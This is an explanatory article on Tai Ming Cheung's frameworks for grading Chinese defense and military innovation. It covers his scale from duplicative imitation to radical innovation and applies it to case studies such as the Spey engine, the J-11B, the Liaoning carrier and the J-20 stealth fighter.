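# Tai Ming Cheung's frameworks for analyzing Chinese defense and military innovation

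## Where the framework came from, to 2010

Tai Ming Cheung's framework for analyzing Chinese defense and military innovation is a set of categories that analysts use to judge how new a Chinese weapon is and what it reveals about the system that made it. A close copy of a Russian fighter and a fighter with a new engine in a new airframe can look equally impressive at a parade. The copy shows that Chinese factories can follow someone else's design, but an original aircraft would show that Chinese laboratories can produce their own designs, which matters much more for what China can build next.

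Cheung developed the framework with Thomas Mahnken, then at the US Naval War College, and Andrew Ross of the University of New Mexico. *Frameworks for Analyzing Chinese Defense and Military Innovation* (2011) arranged it as six "lenses", including a scale that runs from close copying to radical innovation. Most of the parts had been proposed by the end of 2010, several of them by scholars who had been studying Korean manufacturers or American equipment makers rather than China's defense industry.

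Cheung was already reporting on China's arms purchases in 1993, for the *Far Eastern Economic Review*, a Hong Kong news magazine, and in 2009 he published *Fortifying China*, a study of China's defense industry. By 2010 he was a research scientist at the University of California Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), which he later directed, and he headed its project on the Study of Innovation and Technology in China. The US Defense Department paid for the project through its Minerva Initiative, which funds university social science on security questions. Mahnken (2012) told a congressional advisory commission that the whole project had grown out of one of the 24 grants Minerva had awarded by then. The sponsor probably shaped the project's questions. American officials wanted to know what weapons a rival might field, and Cheung and his colleagues needed categories that an analyst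 could apply from outside China, using whatever evidence the country revealed, by accident or by choice.

### The industry before 2010

Cheung (2010), in *The Chinese Defense Economy's Long March from Imitation to Innovation*, described ten state-owned conglomerates with about two million workers and habits left over from decades of central planning. Managers avoided risk and had little experience of competition. His most detailed evidence came from aviation, the subject of his May 2010 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

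In his testimony *Remaking Cinderella*, Cheung (2010) traced the aircraft industry's trouble to the economic reforms of the late 1970s. Beijing cut defense spending and withdrew much of its support from state firms, and the aircraft makers went into a slump that lasted through the 1980s and 1990s. Their leaders made the slump worse by refusing to deal with waste and obsolete plant. When tensions rose in the Taiwan Strait in the mid-1990s, the industry's inability to equip the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, became a security problem.

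At the end of the decade, the central authorities replaced the old administrative structure with corporations, two of them in aviation, and moved research money from failing projects to promising ones. New managers laid off tens of thousands of workers. Perhaps the most important change was that the PLA, and the air force in particular, took the lead in setting requirements and checking the results. Under the old "technology-push" approach, the industry had developed what it was able to develop. An IGCC policy brief, *Innovation in China's Defense Research, Development, and Acquisition System*, describes this as a move from a top-down model to a "coupled" one, in which weapons developers and military users interact. It also warns that serious structural obstacles could keep the system in a "trapped transition".

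After more than a decade of losses, the aviation industry made a profit in 2003, and in 2009 its main company, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), earned $1.4 billion on revenue of $28 billion. By then AVIC held more than 5,300 patents, most of them only a few years old. Cheung presented these gains alongside the industry's weaknesses. Its 250,000 workers were spread across more than 130 large and medium-sized factories and research institutes around the country, many of which duplicated one another's work. The industry still could not mass-produce a high-performance engine, so its two main modern fighters, the J-10 and the J-11, used Russian engines.

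Profits and patents are poor evidence of novelty, since a firm can earn record profits by building copies. Chinese aircraft makers began by copying Soviet designs and moved on to modifying them in the 1970s and 1980s. They developed or proposed more than 30 versions of one fighter, the J-7, between the 1960s and the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia became China's main supplier. Cheung estimated that China bought more than $30 billion of Russian weapons and defense technology between 1992 and 2009.

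The best-known case is the Su-27 fighter. China bought a production license in 1995 and built nearly 100 of the aircraft between 1998 and 2005. It then reverse-engineered the design without permission, called the result the J-11B, and broke off talks about building more under license. Moscow was furious. After the national day flypast of October 2009, Chinese air force officials boasted that more than 90 percent of the 15 types of aircraft on show were indigenous. That figure depends on how "indigenous" is defined, and a generous definition would include the J-11B.

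### Defense innovation, military innovation and absorption

Defense innovation means turning ideas and knowledge into new or improved products and processes, either military or "dual-use" (useful to both soldiers and civilians). Laboratories, arms firms and procurement agencies do most of it, and it need not involve a new weapon. When the Chengdu Aircraft Corporation developed the FC-1, an export fighter that Pakistan flies as the JF-17, it used computer-aided methods from a state research program and cut design and research time by as much as half in some areas. Cheung counted that as innovation in design and project management.

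Military innovation is a change in how armed forces fight, through new technology, doctrine or organization. One of Mahnken's examples is Egypt's inventive use of Soviet-supplied surface-to-air missiles and anti-tank guided weapons in the 1973 war, which gave Israel its worst battlefield defeat. An army can therefore innovate with equipment designed elsewhere, and presumably an innovative defense industry can supply an army that does not innovate. Mahnken thought in 2012 that China's programs were stronger on technology than on doctrine or organization. This did not surprise him, because new equipment often arrives before new ways of using it. The link between innovation in the defense industry and innovation in the armed forces was still unsettled enough that *Assessing the State of Understanding of Defense Innovation*, by Cheung, Mahnken and Ross, later made it a separate research question.

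Absorption is the process of acquiring foreign technology, learning how it works and re-engineering it for local needs. In *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019) use the Spey, a British jet engine from the 1960s, to show how badly absorption can go. In 1975 the Xian Aero-Engine Company signed a deal with Rolls-Royce to produce the Spey under license. It bought advanced machine tools and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training. But it agreed to assemble only ten engines, just four of them from parts it had made itself, because the Chinese side believed that engineers could copy the engine after taking a few samples apart.

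Rolls-Royce's advisers thought this was a mistake because Xian could learn to build the engine only through serial production. Xian kept them out of its production facilities and sent people to question them at their hotels. Progress stalled for about fifteen years, until the Chinese authorities accepted closer cooperation and set up a joint factory for engine components in 1996. China certified its own version of the Spey in about 2003 and began serial production late in that decade. The effort took nearly thirty years, longer than Western or Russian companies need to develop a new generation of engine.

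Cheung and colleagues explain the failure with a distinction from management research. "Potential" absorptive capacity is the ability to find, acquire and understand outside knowledge, and "realized" capacity is the ability to turn that knowledge into output. China had a fair amount of potential capacity but very little realized capacity. Access to a foreign weapon design, whether bought or stolen, is therefore weak evidence that Chinese industry can build the weapon, let alone improve on it.

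### The borrowed ideas

Cheung had to look outside his own field for most of his concepts. In his final report to the US Army, *Understanding China's Efforts to Becoming a Global Defense Science, Technology, and Innovation Leader* (2019), he called research on defense innovation "surprisingly limited", especially on how it might happen in countries that start late. Existing studies mostly dealt with the United States or the Soviet Union during the Cold War, or covered only part of the process.

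Economists and management scholars had studied latecomers much more closely. Linsu Kim's *Imitation to Innovation* (1997) followed South Korean firms that started by copying mature foreign products, learned to improve them, and eventually developed products of their own. A volume Kim edited with Richard Nelson in 2000 provided some of the categories of imitation that Cheung later used. Cheung took the lower part of his scale from this work, along with the ideas that copying is an early stage of learning and that some kinds of copying demand far more research than others.

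Cheung and colleagues acknowledge a weak point in the Korean comparison. Korean and Japanese companies could sign "know-how" contracts that gave them blueprints, access to manufacturing methods and staff exchanges. Arms makers usually cannot, because governments restrict military exports, especially to possible enemies. A country subject to those controls has to develop the technology itself, obtain it by subterfuge, or do both. A Chinese arms firm may therefore go through the same stages as a Korean carmaker, but with less access to foreign expertise.

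Moses Abramovitz, an American economic historian, supplied the logic of catching up in a 1986 article. A country behind the frontier can grow faster than the leaders because it can adopt technology that already exists, but only if it has what he called "social capability", meaning the education and institutions to make use of the opportunity. Cheung's division between "hard" and "soft" capabilities fits this reasoning well. Hard capabilities include research laboratories, factories, investment funds and engineers. Cheung reported, for instance, that 284,000 students graduated between 1999 and 2005 from the seven universities attached to the defense industry's regulator, and that 18 percent of them, or about 51,000, went to work in the defense economy. Soft capabilities, which are harder to count, include the backing of top leaders, regulation and workplace culture. The "Four Mechanisms" campaign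 of the late 1990s tried to improve them through competition for contracts, independent evaluation, stricter supervision and better incentives.

For the upper part of the scale Cheung turned to Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, whose 1990 article asked why established firms so often fail when a product changes only modestly. Their answer was that knowing about a product's components differs from knowing how the components fit together, which they called its architecture. A firm can be excellent at the first and miss a change in the second. Combining the two kinds of change gives four types of innovation:

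| | Components fit together as before | Components fit together in a new way |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing component technology** | Incremental innovation | Architectural innovation |
| **New component technology** | Modular innovation | Radical innovation |

Cheung applied the idea to China's two airliner projects, the ARJ21 and the C919. Chinese engineers designed the aircraft, but foreign suppliers provided most of the components. Local content was only 10 percent for the ARJ21, and the target for the C919 was 30 percent. Cheung classed the projects as architectural innovation.

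Cheung turned Henderson and Clark's grid of innovation types into a ranking. The grid does not treat modular innovation as better or harder than architectural innovation, but Cheung placed it higher on the grounds that new components require advanced laboratories, experienced scientists and heavy investment, whereas rearranging existing ones depends more on organization and marketing. This seems right as a judgment about what China found difficult in 2010. It is less clear that the ranking holds in general, since Henderson and Clark argued that a new architecture can bring down the leading firms in an industry.

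None of this work dealt with armies. Ross (2010) added a framework for them in *On Military Innovation*. It covers three components of military innovation (technology, doctrine and organization) and a continuum of change. Doctrine here means an armed force's accepted ideas about how to fight. The German victories of 1940 show why it helps to keep the components apart. France had tanks and aircraft too, and Germany's advantage came largely from how it organized and used them, which an analyst who assessed only the hardware would have missed.

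Mahnken studied how to notice such changes in time. He had written a history of how American military intelligence tracked foreign innovation between the world wars, and his 2010 brief, *Understanding Military Innovation*, applied that kind of history to China's "anti-access" weapons, which are meant to keep an opponent's forces out of a region. He argued that new ways of war take shape in overlapping phases and that each phase leaves traces, which he listed in his 2012 testimony. While officers are still speculating, they publish articles and form groups to study recent wars. When a force begins experimenting, it sets up trial units and testing grounds and holds war games. When it puts the idea into practice, it creates permanent units, revises doctrine and opens new career paths.

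This method is attractive because some of the evidence appears years before the weapon or tactic. American attachés in Germany in the 1930s read the writings of Heinz Guderian, the tank commander, for clues to German armored doctrine. But the method depends on people who can read the material, and Mahnken complained that only one of the PLA's major doctrinal handbooks had appeared in English by 2012.

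### Between "China only copies" and "China has caught up"

American officials had reason to want better ways to assess China's military progress. Admiral Robert Willard, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told reporters in October 2009 that over the past decade or so China had "exceeded most of our intelligence estimates" of its military capability every year. In January 2011, after the J-20 stealth fighter appeared, Defense Secretary Robert Gates also admitted that the United States had underestimated parts of the Chinese buildup. Cheung had not done better with the J-20. Eight months earlier, he had told the commission that China was unlikely to produce a fighter of that class within a decade without extensive foreign help. Mahnken warned that underestimating China's capabilities risked surprise in a crisis, while overestimating them could feed a regional arms race.

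Analysts lacked a common scale for judging everything between those two errors. The JF-17 shows why they needed one. Chengdu had designed it with modern methods and in much less time than before, and in 2009 AVIC sold 42 of them to Pakistan for $1 billion. But it used a Russian engine, and Pakistan was reportedly trying to refit it with Western radar and avionics. Neither "only a copy" nor "caught up" describes that aircraft accurately. Cheung could be more exact because he graded the parts separately. Chinese industry had become good at modifying designs and integrating other people's components, but its own avionics, radars, fire-control systems and engines trailed those of the leading producers by at least one or two generations.

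## The 2011 framework and its scale from copying to radical innovation

Cheung and colleagues set out the framework in a policy brief in September 2011, and it became a chapter of Cheung's edited book *Forging China's Military Might* in 2014. Its six lenses cover an innovation's inputs, development and outputs. The fourth lens is the scale from copying to radical innovation. The other five matter because analysts often cannot place a weapon on the scale by looking at the weapon alone.

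### The six lenses

The first lens is which *components* have changed. Ross had already divided these into technology, doctrine and organization. In the German victories of 1940, the changes were mainly in doctrine and organization.

*Capacity* means a country's potential to innovate with the people, money and institutions it has. It covers both the hard and the soft capabilities that Cheung had described in 2010. As one measure of capacity, Cheung reported that 35 percent of the graduates who entered the defense economy from its affiliated universities had advanced degrees. Capacity can also vary widely within one country. Cheung (2013), in *The Chinese Defense Economy in the Early 2010s*, put research and development spending in 2010 at about 10 percent of revenue for the two main space and missile companies, but at less than 2 percent for the two that make ordnance.

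The third lens, *process*, is about how far an innovation has progressed. Mahnken (2012), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, divided the process into speculation, experimentation and implementation. He thought most major military innovations began when a force recognized a pressing problem that it could not solve by improving what it already had. For China, he expected the problem to be how to keep American air and naval power out of a conflict over Taiwan. An analyst who knows the problem can tell which articles and trials to look for.

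*Degree* is how new the innovation is, which the scale is used to grade. *Scope* most naturally means breadth, or whether the change affects one weapon, one branch of industry or most of the armed forces. In *How China's Defense Innovation System Is Advancing the Country's Military Technological Rise*, Cheung (2018) described how the Chinese authorities mobilized people and money from across the country for a few strategically critical programs, while modernizing almost the whole defense industry at a more ordinary pace. A breakthrough in one of the favored programs is therefore weak evidence of innovation elsewhere in the industry, such as in a tank factory.

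The last lens is *systems* of innovation, where the question is how well everyone involved works together. Dew and Lewis (2022), in *System-on-System Competition in Defense Innovation*, define a defense innovation system as a network of agents that generate, spread and use defense technology, with support from local institutions. In his 2018 brief, Cheung sorted the influences on such a system into catalytic, input, process, institutional and output factors. Catalytic factors are outside forces that push the system beyond routine work: threats, top leaders' support and major shifts in technology. He considered them essential but not sufficient, since a leader's backing achieves little without plans and funds to carry it out. (The "process factors" in that brief, such as procedures for buying weapons, have nothing to do with Mahnken's three phases.)

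### The categories of the scale

The fullest version of the scale, with three categories of imitation and five of innovation, appears in the 2019 report that Cheung and colleagues wrote for the Naval Postgraduate School. Two of the examples in the table, the re-engineered Su-27 and the nuclear and missile programs, are Cheung's own. The other six are illustrations that do not come from him.

| Category | Definition | What a country needs | Example |
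|---|---|---|---|
| **Duplicative imitation** | A close copy, usually of a foreign product, with little or no improvement | Access to the original and a factory that can reproduce it; virtually no development work | The J-6, a Chinese-built version of the Soviet MiG-19 fighter |
| **Creative imitation** | A copy with new performance features | A little research, mostly on less important parts, and the skill to fit domestic components into a foreign design | Later versions of the J-7, which began as a copy of the Soviet MiG-21 |
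| **Creative adaptation** | A product that starts from foreign technology but can differ from it significantly | Reverse engineering, and much more research to refine the product | The J-11B, China's re-engineered Su-27 |
| **Crossover innovation** | A joint product with a foreign partner that passes on substantial knowledge | A willing partner, and local researchers who can later work independently | The Z-15 helicopter, a joint project with the European firm Eurocopter |
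| **Incremental innovation** | A limited improvement to the country's own existing design | Good organization and management more than original research | The J-10B, an update of the J-10 fighter |
| **Architectural innovation** | A new way of linking components, with the core design concepts unchanged | Systems integration, suitable doctrine and close ties between producers, suppliers and users | A ballistic missile adapted to hit ships |
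| **Component (or modular) innovation** | New component technology in an existing design | Advanced laboratories, experienced scientists and large investments | A new Chinese engine in an existing fighter |
| **Radical innovation** | Breakthroughs in both the components and the architecture | World-class research in many fields, deep financial resources and a willingness to take risks | China's nuclear weapons and strategic missiles of the 1960s and 1970s |

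Chinese officials draw the line between imitation and innovation differently. Their term "indigenous innovation" includes "original innovation", which Cheung and colleagues match with the top of the scale, and "integrated innovation", which resembles architectural innovation. It also includes "re-innovation", the result of absorbing foreign technology, which Cheung and colleagues match with creative adaptation. The J-11B can therefore be indigenous innovation under the Chinese definition and advanced imitation on the 2011 scale.

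The list has changed. In his September 2010 brief, Cheung described an "innovation ladder" with incremental and architectural innovation on the lower rungs and modular and radical innovation above them. Mahnken's summary of Cheung's 2011 journal article has seven categories, including the three kinds of imitation but not crossover innovation, which is in the 2019 list. In 2018 Cheung used the term "advanced imitation", which he and his colleagues treated a year later as another name for creative adaptation. Two other labels, "incremental imitation" in the 2018 brief and "creative innovation" at one point in Mahnken's summary, look like slips, since neither is among the seven or the eight categories.

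A more serious problem is that the categories are based on different criteria, so one weapon can fit in two of them. The three kinds of imitation depend on how far a product departs from a foreign original, while crossover innovation depends on who took part. Incremental innovation depends on the size of an improvement, and the top three categories on which part of the design is new.

China's first aircraft carrier, the *Liaoning*, could fit two categories on the scale. Cheung (2014), in *The Current State of Defense Innovation in China and Future Prospects*, reported that Chinese officials wanted people to regard the ship as wholly indigenous because Chinese suppliers had provided its engines, radar, command facilities and landing equipment. But the ship was a rebuilt vessel from Ukraine, and Cheung noted that the shipbuilders had needed it as a starting point. Putting Chinese equipment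 in a foreign hull seems like creative imitation. If some of the equipment involved new technology, the project could also count as component innovation, five rows further down the table.

The framework also leaves unclear to whom a product has to be new. Cheung counts China's nuclear weapons and strategic missiles as radical innovation, although the United States and the Soviet Union had already built both. They were new to China, but a foreign weapon is also new to China when a Chinese factory first copies it. The classification makes more sense if the scale measures how much a country's own scientists had to work out for themselves. The Soviet Union gave China extensive technical help in the 1950s, but after the split in 1960 Chinese scientists had to do much more alone. To apply the scale this way, an analyst needs to know how a weapon was developed as well as what it can do.

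### Disruptive and radical innovation

"Disruptive" and "radical" are easy to confuse, and Cheung's varying usage adds to the confusion. In *The J-20 Fighter Aircraft and the State of China's Defense Science, Technology* (2011), Cheung contrasted disruptive approaches with "incremental and sustaining" work. In 2018 he listed disruptive innovation alongside architectural and component innovation, as one of the higher and riskier forms. *The Future of China's Military Innovation*, Becker's review of the 2014 book, describes a spectrum that ends in "disruptive and radical innovation". The 2019 list has no disruptive category.

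"Radical" describes technology in which both the components and the way they fit together are new, while "disruptive" describes the effect of a new product or method that undercuts the established way of doing a task and those who depend on it. Mahnken named anti-ship ballistic missiles, along with information warfare and anti-satellite weapons, among the areas where China's work could yield disruptive innovation. Such a missile may be only an architectural innovation, because most of its technology already exists. But the United States relies on aircraft carriers to project power across the Pacific, and a land-based missile that could reliably hit a moving carrier would threaten that approach. Conversely, a new fighter might have new engines, materials and shape, yet still do the same job as the fighter it replaced.

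China's leaders appear to have cared more about disruption than about novelty. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces, held an emergency meeting. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, insisted that the country should develop whatever the enemy feared most, according to General Zhang Wannian's biography, which Cheung cites. A modified old weapon could meet that standard.

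The 2019 list is probably better without a disruptive category, because whether a weapon is disruptive depends partly on the opponent's forces and how quickly they adapt. An analyst could in principle decide whether a weapon is radical from the project's blueprints and history alone.

### The J-20 in January 2011

The J-20 stealth fighter first appeared in pictures online. Its first publicized test flight was in January 2011, while Defense Secretary Gates was in Beijing. In his assessment published that month, Cheung did not place the aircraft on the scale, writing that it was difficult to tell whether the J-20 was an incremental innovation, a breakthrough or "something in between".

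He could not judge three things from pictures. How visible the aircraft was to radar depended on its radar-absorbing materials as well as its shape. The newest Western fighters had electronically scanned radars and advanced sensors, and he saw few signs that Chinese industry had mastered these. Stealth fighters were also supposed to be highly maneuverable and cruise at high speed, which required very good engines. He thought that meeting even some of these requirements would be a remarkable breakthrough.

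Cheung did not apply the six lenses one by one, but his evidence allows it. The placements here are illustrations, except where he is named. Under components, the J-20 was a change in technology only. A test flight does not show how the air force will fight with an aircraft or what units it will create. Under process, it had reached experimentation at most. Cheung expected another five to ten years before serial production and operational service.

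He wrote most about capacity. He estimated that in the mid-1990s China was struggling to produce combat aircraft that were 20 to 30 years behind the rest of the world, and that the J-10 and J-11 had since cut the gap with the best Western models to 10 or 15 years. But the industry was still well short of world standards in materials, electronics and engines. In 2010 China had asked Russia for the Type 117S, the engine used in Russia's own stealth prototype.

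Cheung thought the J-20 enjoyed special status, with ample funding, access to foreign technology and support from the leadership, while most of the defense industry was doing incremental work. The aircraft's test flight apparently surprised President Hu Jintao, and Cheung later suggested that fragmentation may have been a major reason. Separate units handled research, testing, procurement, production and maintenance, and the links between them were often improvised.

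The J-20's degree of innovation is the hardest to determine. If Chinese engineers designed the airframe but used existing engines and electronics, architectural innovation would be the best fit. If the engine and radar were also new and Chinese, the aircraft would be closer to radical innovation, at least by Chinese standards, since the United States had been fielding stealth aircraft for two decades. If the airframe derived from a foreign design, the J-20 would be a creative adaptation. The request for Russian engines provisionally favors architectural innovation.

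### Problems with the scale

Cheung's early forecasts assumed something like a "ladder" that countries climb one rung at a time. In 2010 he expected China's defense economy to become a full innovator by the middle or later part of the decade, mainly through incremental and architectural work. He expected sustained modular innovation only in the latter half of the decade, and radical innovation only well into the 2020s. In the September 2010 brief, he thought the defense economy as a whole would probably need 5 to 10 years beyond 2020 to master radical innovation. In the June 2011 journal article, he changed this to "another decade or more".

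The nuclear and missile programs departed from that order, achieving what Cheung calls radical innovation while China's aircraft makers were still copying Soviet designs. He attributed this to the leadership's belief that the regime's survival was at stake, which led it to concentrate resources, allow unusual flexibility and support the programs from the top. In 2018 he described skipping stages, or "leap-frogging", as a central aim of China's defense reforms from the outset. Catalytic factors were so important to his account because he thought defense innovation systems normally stick to incremental work.

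The order of the categories is therefore more useful as a guide to what an industry can do routinely than as a rule about what must come first. A country can also be at several points on the scale at once, so any single grade for China averages over differences between its industries. In his January 2014 brief, Cheung judged that the space and missile industries were capable of mid-level innovation, while aviation, shipbuilding and ordnance were still mixing high-end imitation with lower-end innovation.

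A higher category does not mean a more effective weapon either. In the same brief, Cheung described two strategies that China seemed to be pursuing. The "good enough" strategy is to build affordable weapons in quantities that could overwhelm a more advanced but smaller force. The "gold-plated" strategy is to match the best American weapons at enormous cost, and China could probably afford only small numbers of such weapons. He thought the PLA and the defense industry were mainly following the "good enough" strategy, and that it suited their plans for keeping American forces at a distance.

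Imitation also saves time. Cheung and colleagues cite a 1985 CIA assessment that stolen Western technology could shorten Soviet weapons research by up to two years for projects in advanced stages and up to five for those in early stages. A copy that arrives five years sooner may well be more useful in a war than an original design. An analyst estimating military effect would do better to start with components (whether the armed forces have changed how they fight) and scope (how many units have the new equipment).

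The higher categories still matter because a country with strong laboratories can keep developing its own weapons if foreign suppliers stop cooperating, while one that depends on adapting foreign weapons needs a continuing supply of them. In 2010 Cheung warned that Russia's growing distrust could seriously slow China's progress.

The most serious difficulty is that outside observers can find it hard to tell the categories apart, even with good information. Cheung and colleagues admit that incremental and architectural innovation depend on the same organizational and management improvements, and that distinguishing them is "a major analytical challenge". For the higher categories, the evidence is often hidden inside an engine or a radar.

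The other lenses can help to narrow the range. If a country has never mass-produced a good fighter engine, its new fighter probably doesn't contain a revolutionary one. But this reasoning can become circular. Analysts grade weapons partly to learn what an industry can do, and if they base the grade on what they already believe about the industry, they learn nothing new from it. Cheung's poor forecast in 2010, before the J-20 appeared, was based on a reasonable view of the industry's capacity. The request for Russian engines was more useful evidence because it bore on what Chinese engineers lacked for their latest fighters and did not depend on anyone's general opinion of Chinese industry.

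## Judging China's weapons industry, 2014 to 2026

*Forging China's Military Might* (2014), Cheung's collection of essays from a 2011 conference, contained the first broad judgment of the industry under the framework. In the framework chapter, Cheung, Mahnken and Ross concluded that most Chinese advances so far had been incremental rather than disruptive, and that they owed more to technology than to changes in doctrine or organization. Becker thought the first point was uncontroversial, since it is probably true of most countries. He expected more argument over the second, because scholars had spent twenty years writing about the PLA's reforms. That objection isn't very strong, because an army can reorganize repeatedly without changing how it fights.

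Susan Puska, Debra Geary and Joe McReynolds studied the PLA's military representatives, who are supposed to check the quality of weapons at every stage of production. They found the system redundant, fragmented and largely ineffectual. In 2010 and 2011 the navy tried out changes that other services were to adopt if they worked, but Becker thought the effort had made no progress. The scale can easily miss poor inspection, since a highly original design can still be badly made.

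In a book of loosely connected essays, Richard Bitzinger, Michael Raska and colleagues compared China with other arms producers in shipbuilding, aviation and space launch vehicles. They put China in the lower part of the second tier, among the "adapters and modifiers" of other countries' technology. They called its naval shipbuilding "remarkable, yet short of impressive", partly because the shipyards still needed foreign components that might run short in a war. Their ranking compares whole countries, whereas Cheung's scale grades individual products.

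The industry's finances looked much better than its ranking. In January 2014, Cheung put the 2012 revenue of nine of the ten state defense corporations at 1.412 trillion yuan ($233 billion). The industry had chronically lost money until the early 2000s, but he estimated its profits at 85 billion yuan. However, probably only about a quarter of the corporations' income came from defense work, and old planning rules limited profit on military contracts to 5 percent of costs.

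The revenue figure is more useful for estimating what the PLA spends. A quarter of 1.412 trillion yuan is about 350 billion, of which exports made up less than 10 billion. Official explanations of the defense budget implied only about 220 billion yuan for equipment. Cheung concluded that China was spending at least 50 percent more on developing and buying weapons than the official figures suggested.

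With this money, China was developing or producing more than half a dozen combat and transport aircraft at once, more than any other country. Cheung warned against mistaking the number of programs for quality. The carrier *Liaoning* and its J-15 fighter had both been developed from foreign platforms. China aimed to reach the top tier by the beginning of the 2020s, but Cheung thought it might need considerably longer.

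In 2019, Cheung and colleagues returned to the *Liaoning*, whose refit had taken six or seven years. Shipbuilders had to repair a badly rusted hull, rebuild the main engine and supply almost everything else, down to the wiring and pipes. Cheung and colleagues considered this a major step for the shipbuilding industry but a smaller one for the navy, which mainly gained a ship for training pilots and deck crews. The next carrier, the Type 001A, kept the size and ski-jump deck of the *Liaoning* but had a better hangar, ammunition lifts and electronics. The team classed the new ship as incremental innovation.

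### What moves a country up the scale

The scale can show that one carrier is more original than another, but it does not explain how an industry becomes able to build the more original one. Cheung took up that question in 2018, using five groups of factors from a companion brief, *Critical Factors in Enabling Defense Innovation*.

| Factors | What they cover | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|
| **Catalytic** | Threats, top leaders' support, major shifts in technology | The American-led victory in the 1991 Gulf War alarmed Chinese leaders, who pressed the industry for better weapons |
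| **Input** | Foreign and civilian technology, money, people | In 2015 Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion, the policy of joining the civilian and defense economies, a national priority |
| **Process** | Plans, procedures for buying weapons, contacts between developers and users | The defense industry's plan for 2016–2020 put more weight on original work and less on absorption |
| **Institutional** | Corporations, regulators, incentives, market structure | Until the end of the 1990s, the state arms makers obstructed innovation to protect their own interests |
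| **Output** | Production, maintenance, sales, demand from users | Factories lost skilled workers when military orders fell in the 1980s, and later struggled to build advanced equipment in quantity |

Cheung called the Chinese model "absorptive-statist" because the industry advanced mainly by absorbing foreign technology, and state and military agencies under the Communist Party decided what it should develop. Xi was giving market forces a larger role, promoting original work and trying to bring civilian and defense firms together, but Cheung judged that in the late 2010s Chinese projects were still most likely to produce advanced imitation.

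The brief's most useful claim is that different factors matter at different stages. While an industry is mostly absorbing foreign technology, it gains most from access to that technology and from better management and quality control. Once it turns to original design, it needs strong laboratories and a procurement system that works closely with them. If that is right, China could not reach the top of the scale just by doing more of what had worked since the late 1990s.

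But Cheung did not weight the factors, and his account of the main cause changed. In 2018 he called the catalytic factors fundamental, above all the support of top leaders. A year later, he and his colleagues argued that foreign technology and the industry's growing ability to absorb it had made the biggest difference. Both could be true if the leaders' support started the change and foreign technology made it so fast. But anyone forecasting the next ten years would want to know how well China could manage without foreign technology.

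China is also a poor test of the five groups, because many of the ideas behind them came from studying China. In 2021 Cheung introduced a journal series that extended the approach to other countries. It covered Israel and Singapore as small countries with advanced capabilities, Russia and North Korea as closed authoritarian powers, China and India as large states trying to catch up, and the United States. North Korea is probably an especially good test, because its leaders strongly support weapons programs but have far less money and foreign technology to give them.

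### Three technology transfers

The 2019 report has three case studies of how Chinese firms learned from foreign ones. Cheung and colleagues blamed the long struggle with the Spey engine on neglect as well as the tiny initial order. China's leaders put nuclear weapons, missiles and space first in the 1960s and 1970s, then cut military budgets in the 1980s. China invested only 150 million yuan in another engine, the WP-6, over twenty years, which was about 5 percent of the cost of a comparable Western program. As late as 2010, the Chinese Academy of Engineering had just five aero-engine experts, most of them retired.

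China had much more success with the Su-27. Shenyang Aircraft at first struggled with manufacturing methods a generation ahead of its own, but by the early 2000s it was producing the fighter at the maximum rate. When Russia objected to the J-11B, the Chinese side replied that it was a new aircraft with better avionics, composite materials and more advanced weapons. Chinese engineers also developed the J-15 from a Su-33 prototype obtained from Ukraine, and apparently the J-16 from the Su-30. Moscow and Beijing settled their differences in the early 2010s and resumed talks on major arms sales, so the copying did China less harm than Cheung had feared in 2010.

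Boeing deliberately shared much of the knowledge. Chinese factories were the only suppliers of the 787 airliner's composite rudder and fin and some of its composite fairings, and Boeing had a joint venture with AVIC in Tianjin to produce composite structures. China's own airliner, the C919, which first flew in May 2017, is 15 percent composite by weight, compared with 50 percent for the 787. Its avionics come from a joint venture between AVIC and General Electric, and much of their technology originated at a company that had supplied a processing unit for the Eurofighter combat aircraft. Even with this help, the C919's technology was 10 to 15 years behind that of the newest Airbus and Boeing models.

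The main difference between the Spey and the other two cases seems to be how much practice the manufacturers had. Xian made the parts for four engines, while Shenyang built about a hundred Su-27s and Chinese factories had worked with Boeing for more than thirty years.

### How hard it is to copy a modern weapon

In 2018 Cheung described absorption as "a low-risk, high-reward enterprise". Copying a design that already works saves time and money. By contrast, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern weapons have become so complex that copying the best of them is much harder than it was a century ago.

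Their argument starts with the growing number of parts in weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 needs 5.6 million. Each additional part can interfere with others, and small errors can ruin the result. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

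A country that copies weapons therefore needs its own advanced laboratories, test facilities and machine tools before stolen designs are much use. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Hackers also cannot download much of the necessary knowledge because it is "tacit", meaning that engineers gain it through experience and cannot fully write it down.

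Gilli and Gilli compare China with an earlier rising power, imperial Germany, which took only three to five years to match the *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete in 1906. China had much better access to foreign technology when it set out to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs, and China obtained an American F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. Yet China's J-20 entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work began, and still fell short of the F-22. An engine intended for it exploded in a ground test in 2015. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display were using Russian engines again.

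In an interview with Gady (2019), Mauro Gilli said the most common objection came from political scientists, who believed a sufficiently determined government would find a way. He replied that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in tests.

The engines are the most convincing part of the case, and the J-20's shape is weaker evidence. Gilli and Gilli treat its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, as poor design and a sign that China could not fully copy the F-22, which has none. But Chengdu's designers may have wanted a different kind of aircraft. If so, the canards reflect different compromises, and the J-20 is less useful for judging how hard copying is.

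Cheung and the Gillis disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both rely on absorptive capacity. The Spey would have made a good example for the Gillis. Cheung's "low-risk" description fits the Su-27, for which Shenyang had a license, complete aircraft, Russian instructors and a long production run. The description is also accurate about design, since a copier knows that the original works, but it understates the difficulty of manufacturing. The Gillis better explain what happens when a country has only data and wreckage, or when the hardest part is an engine.

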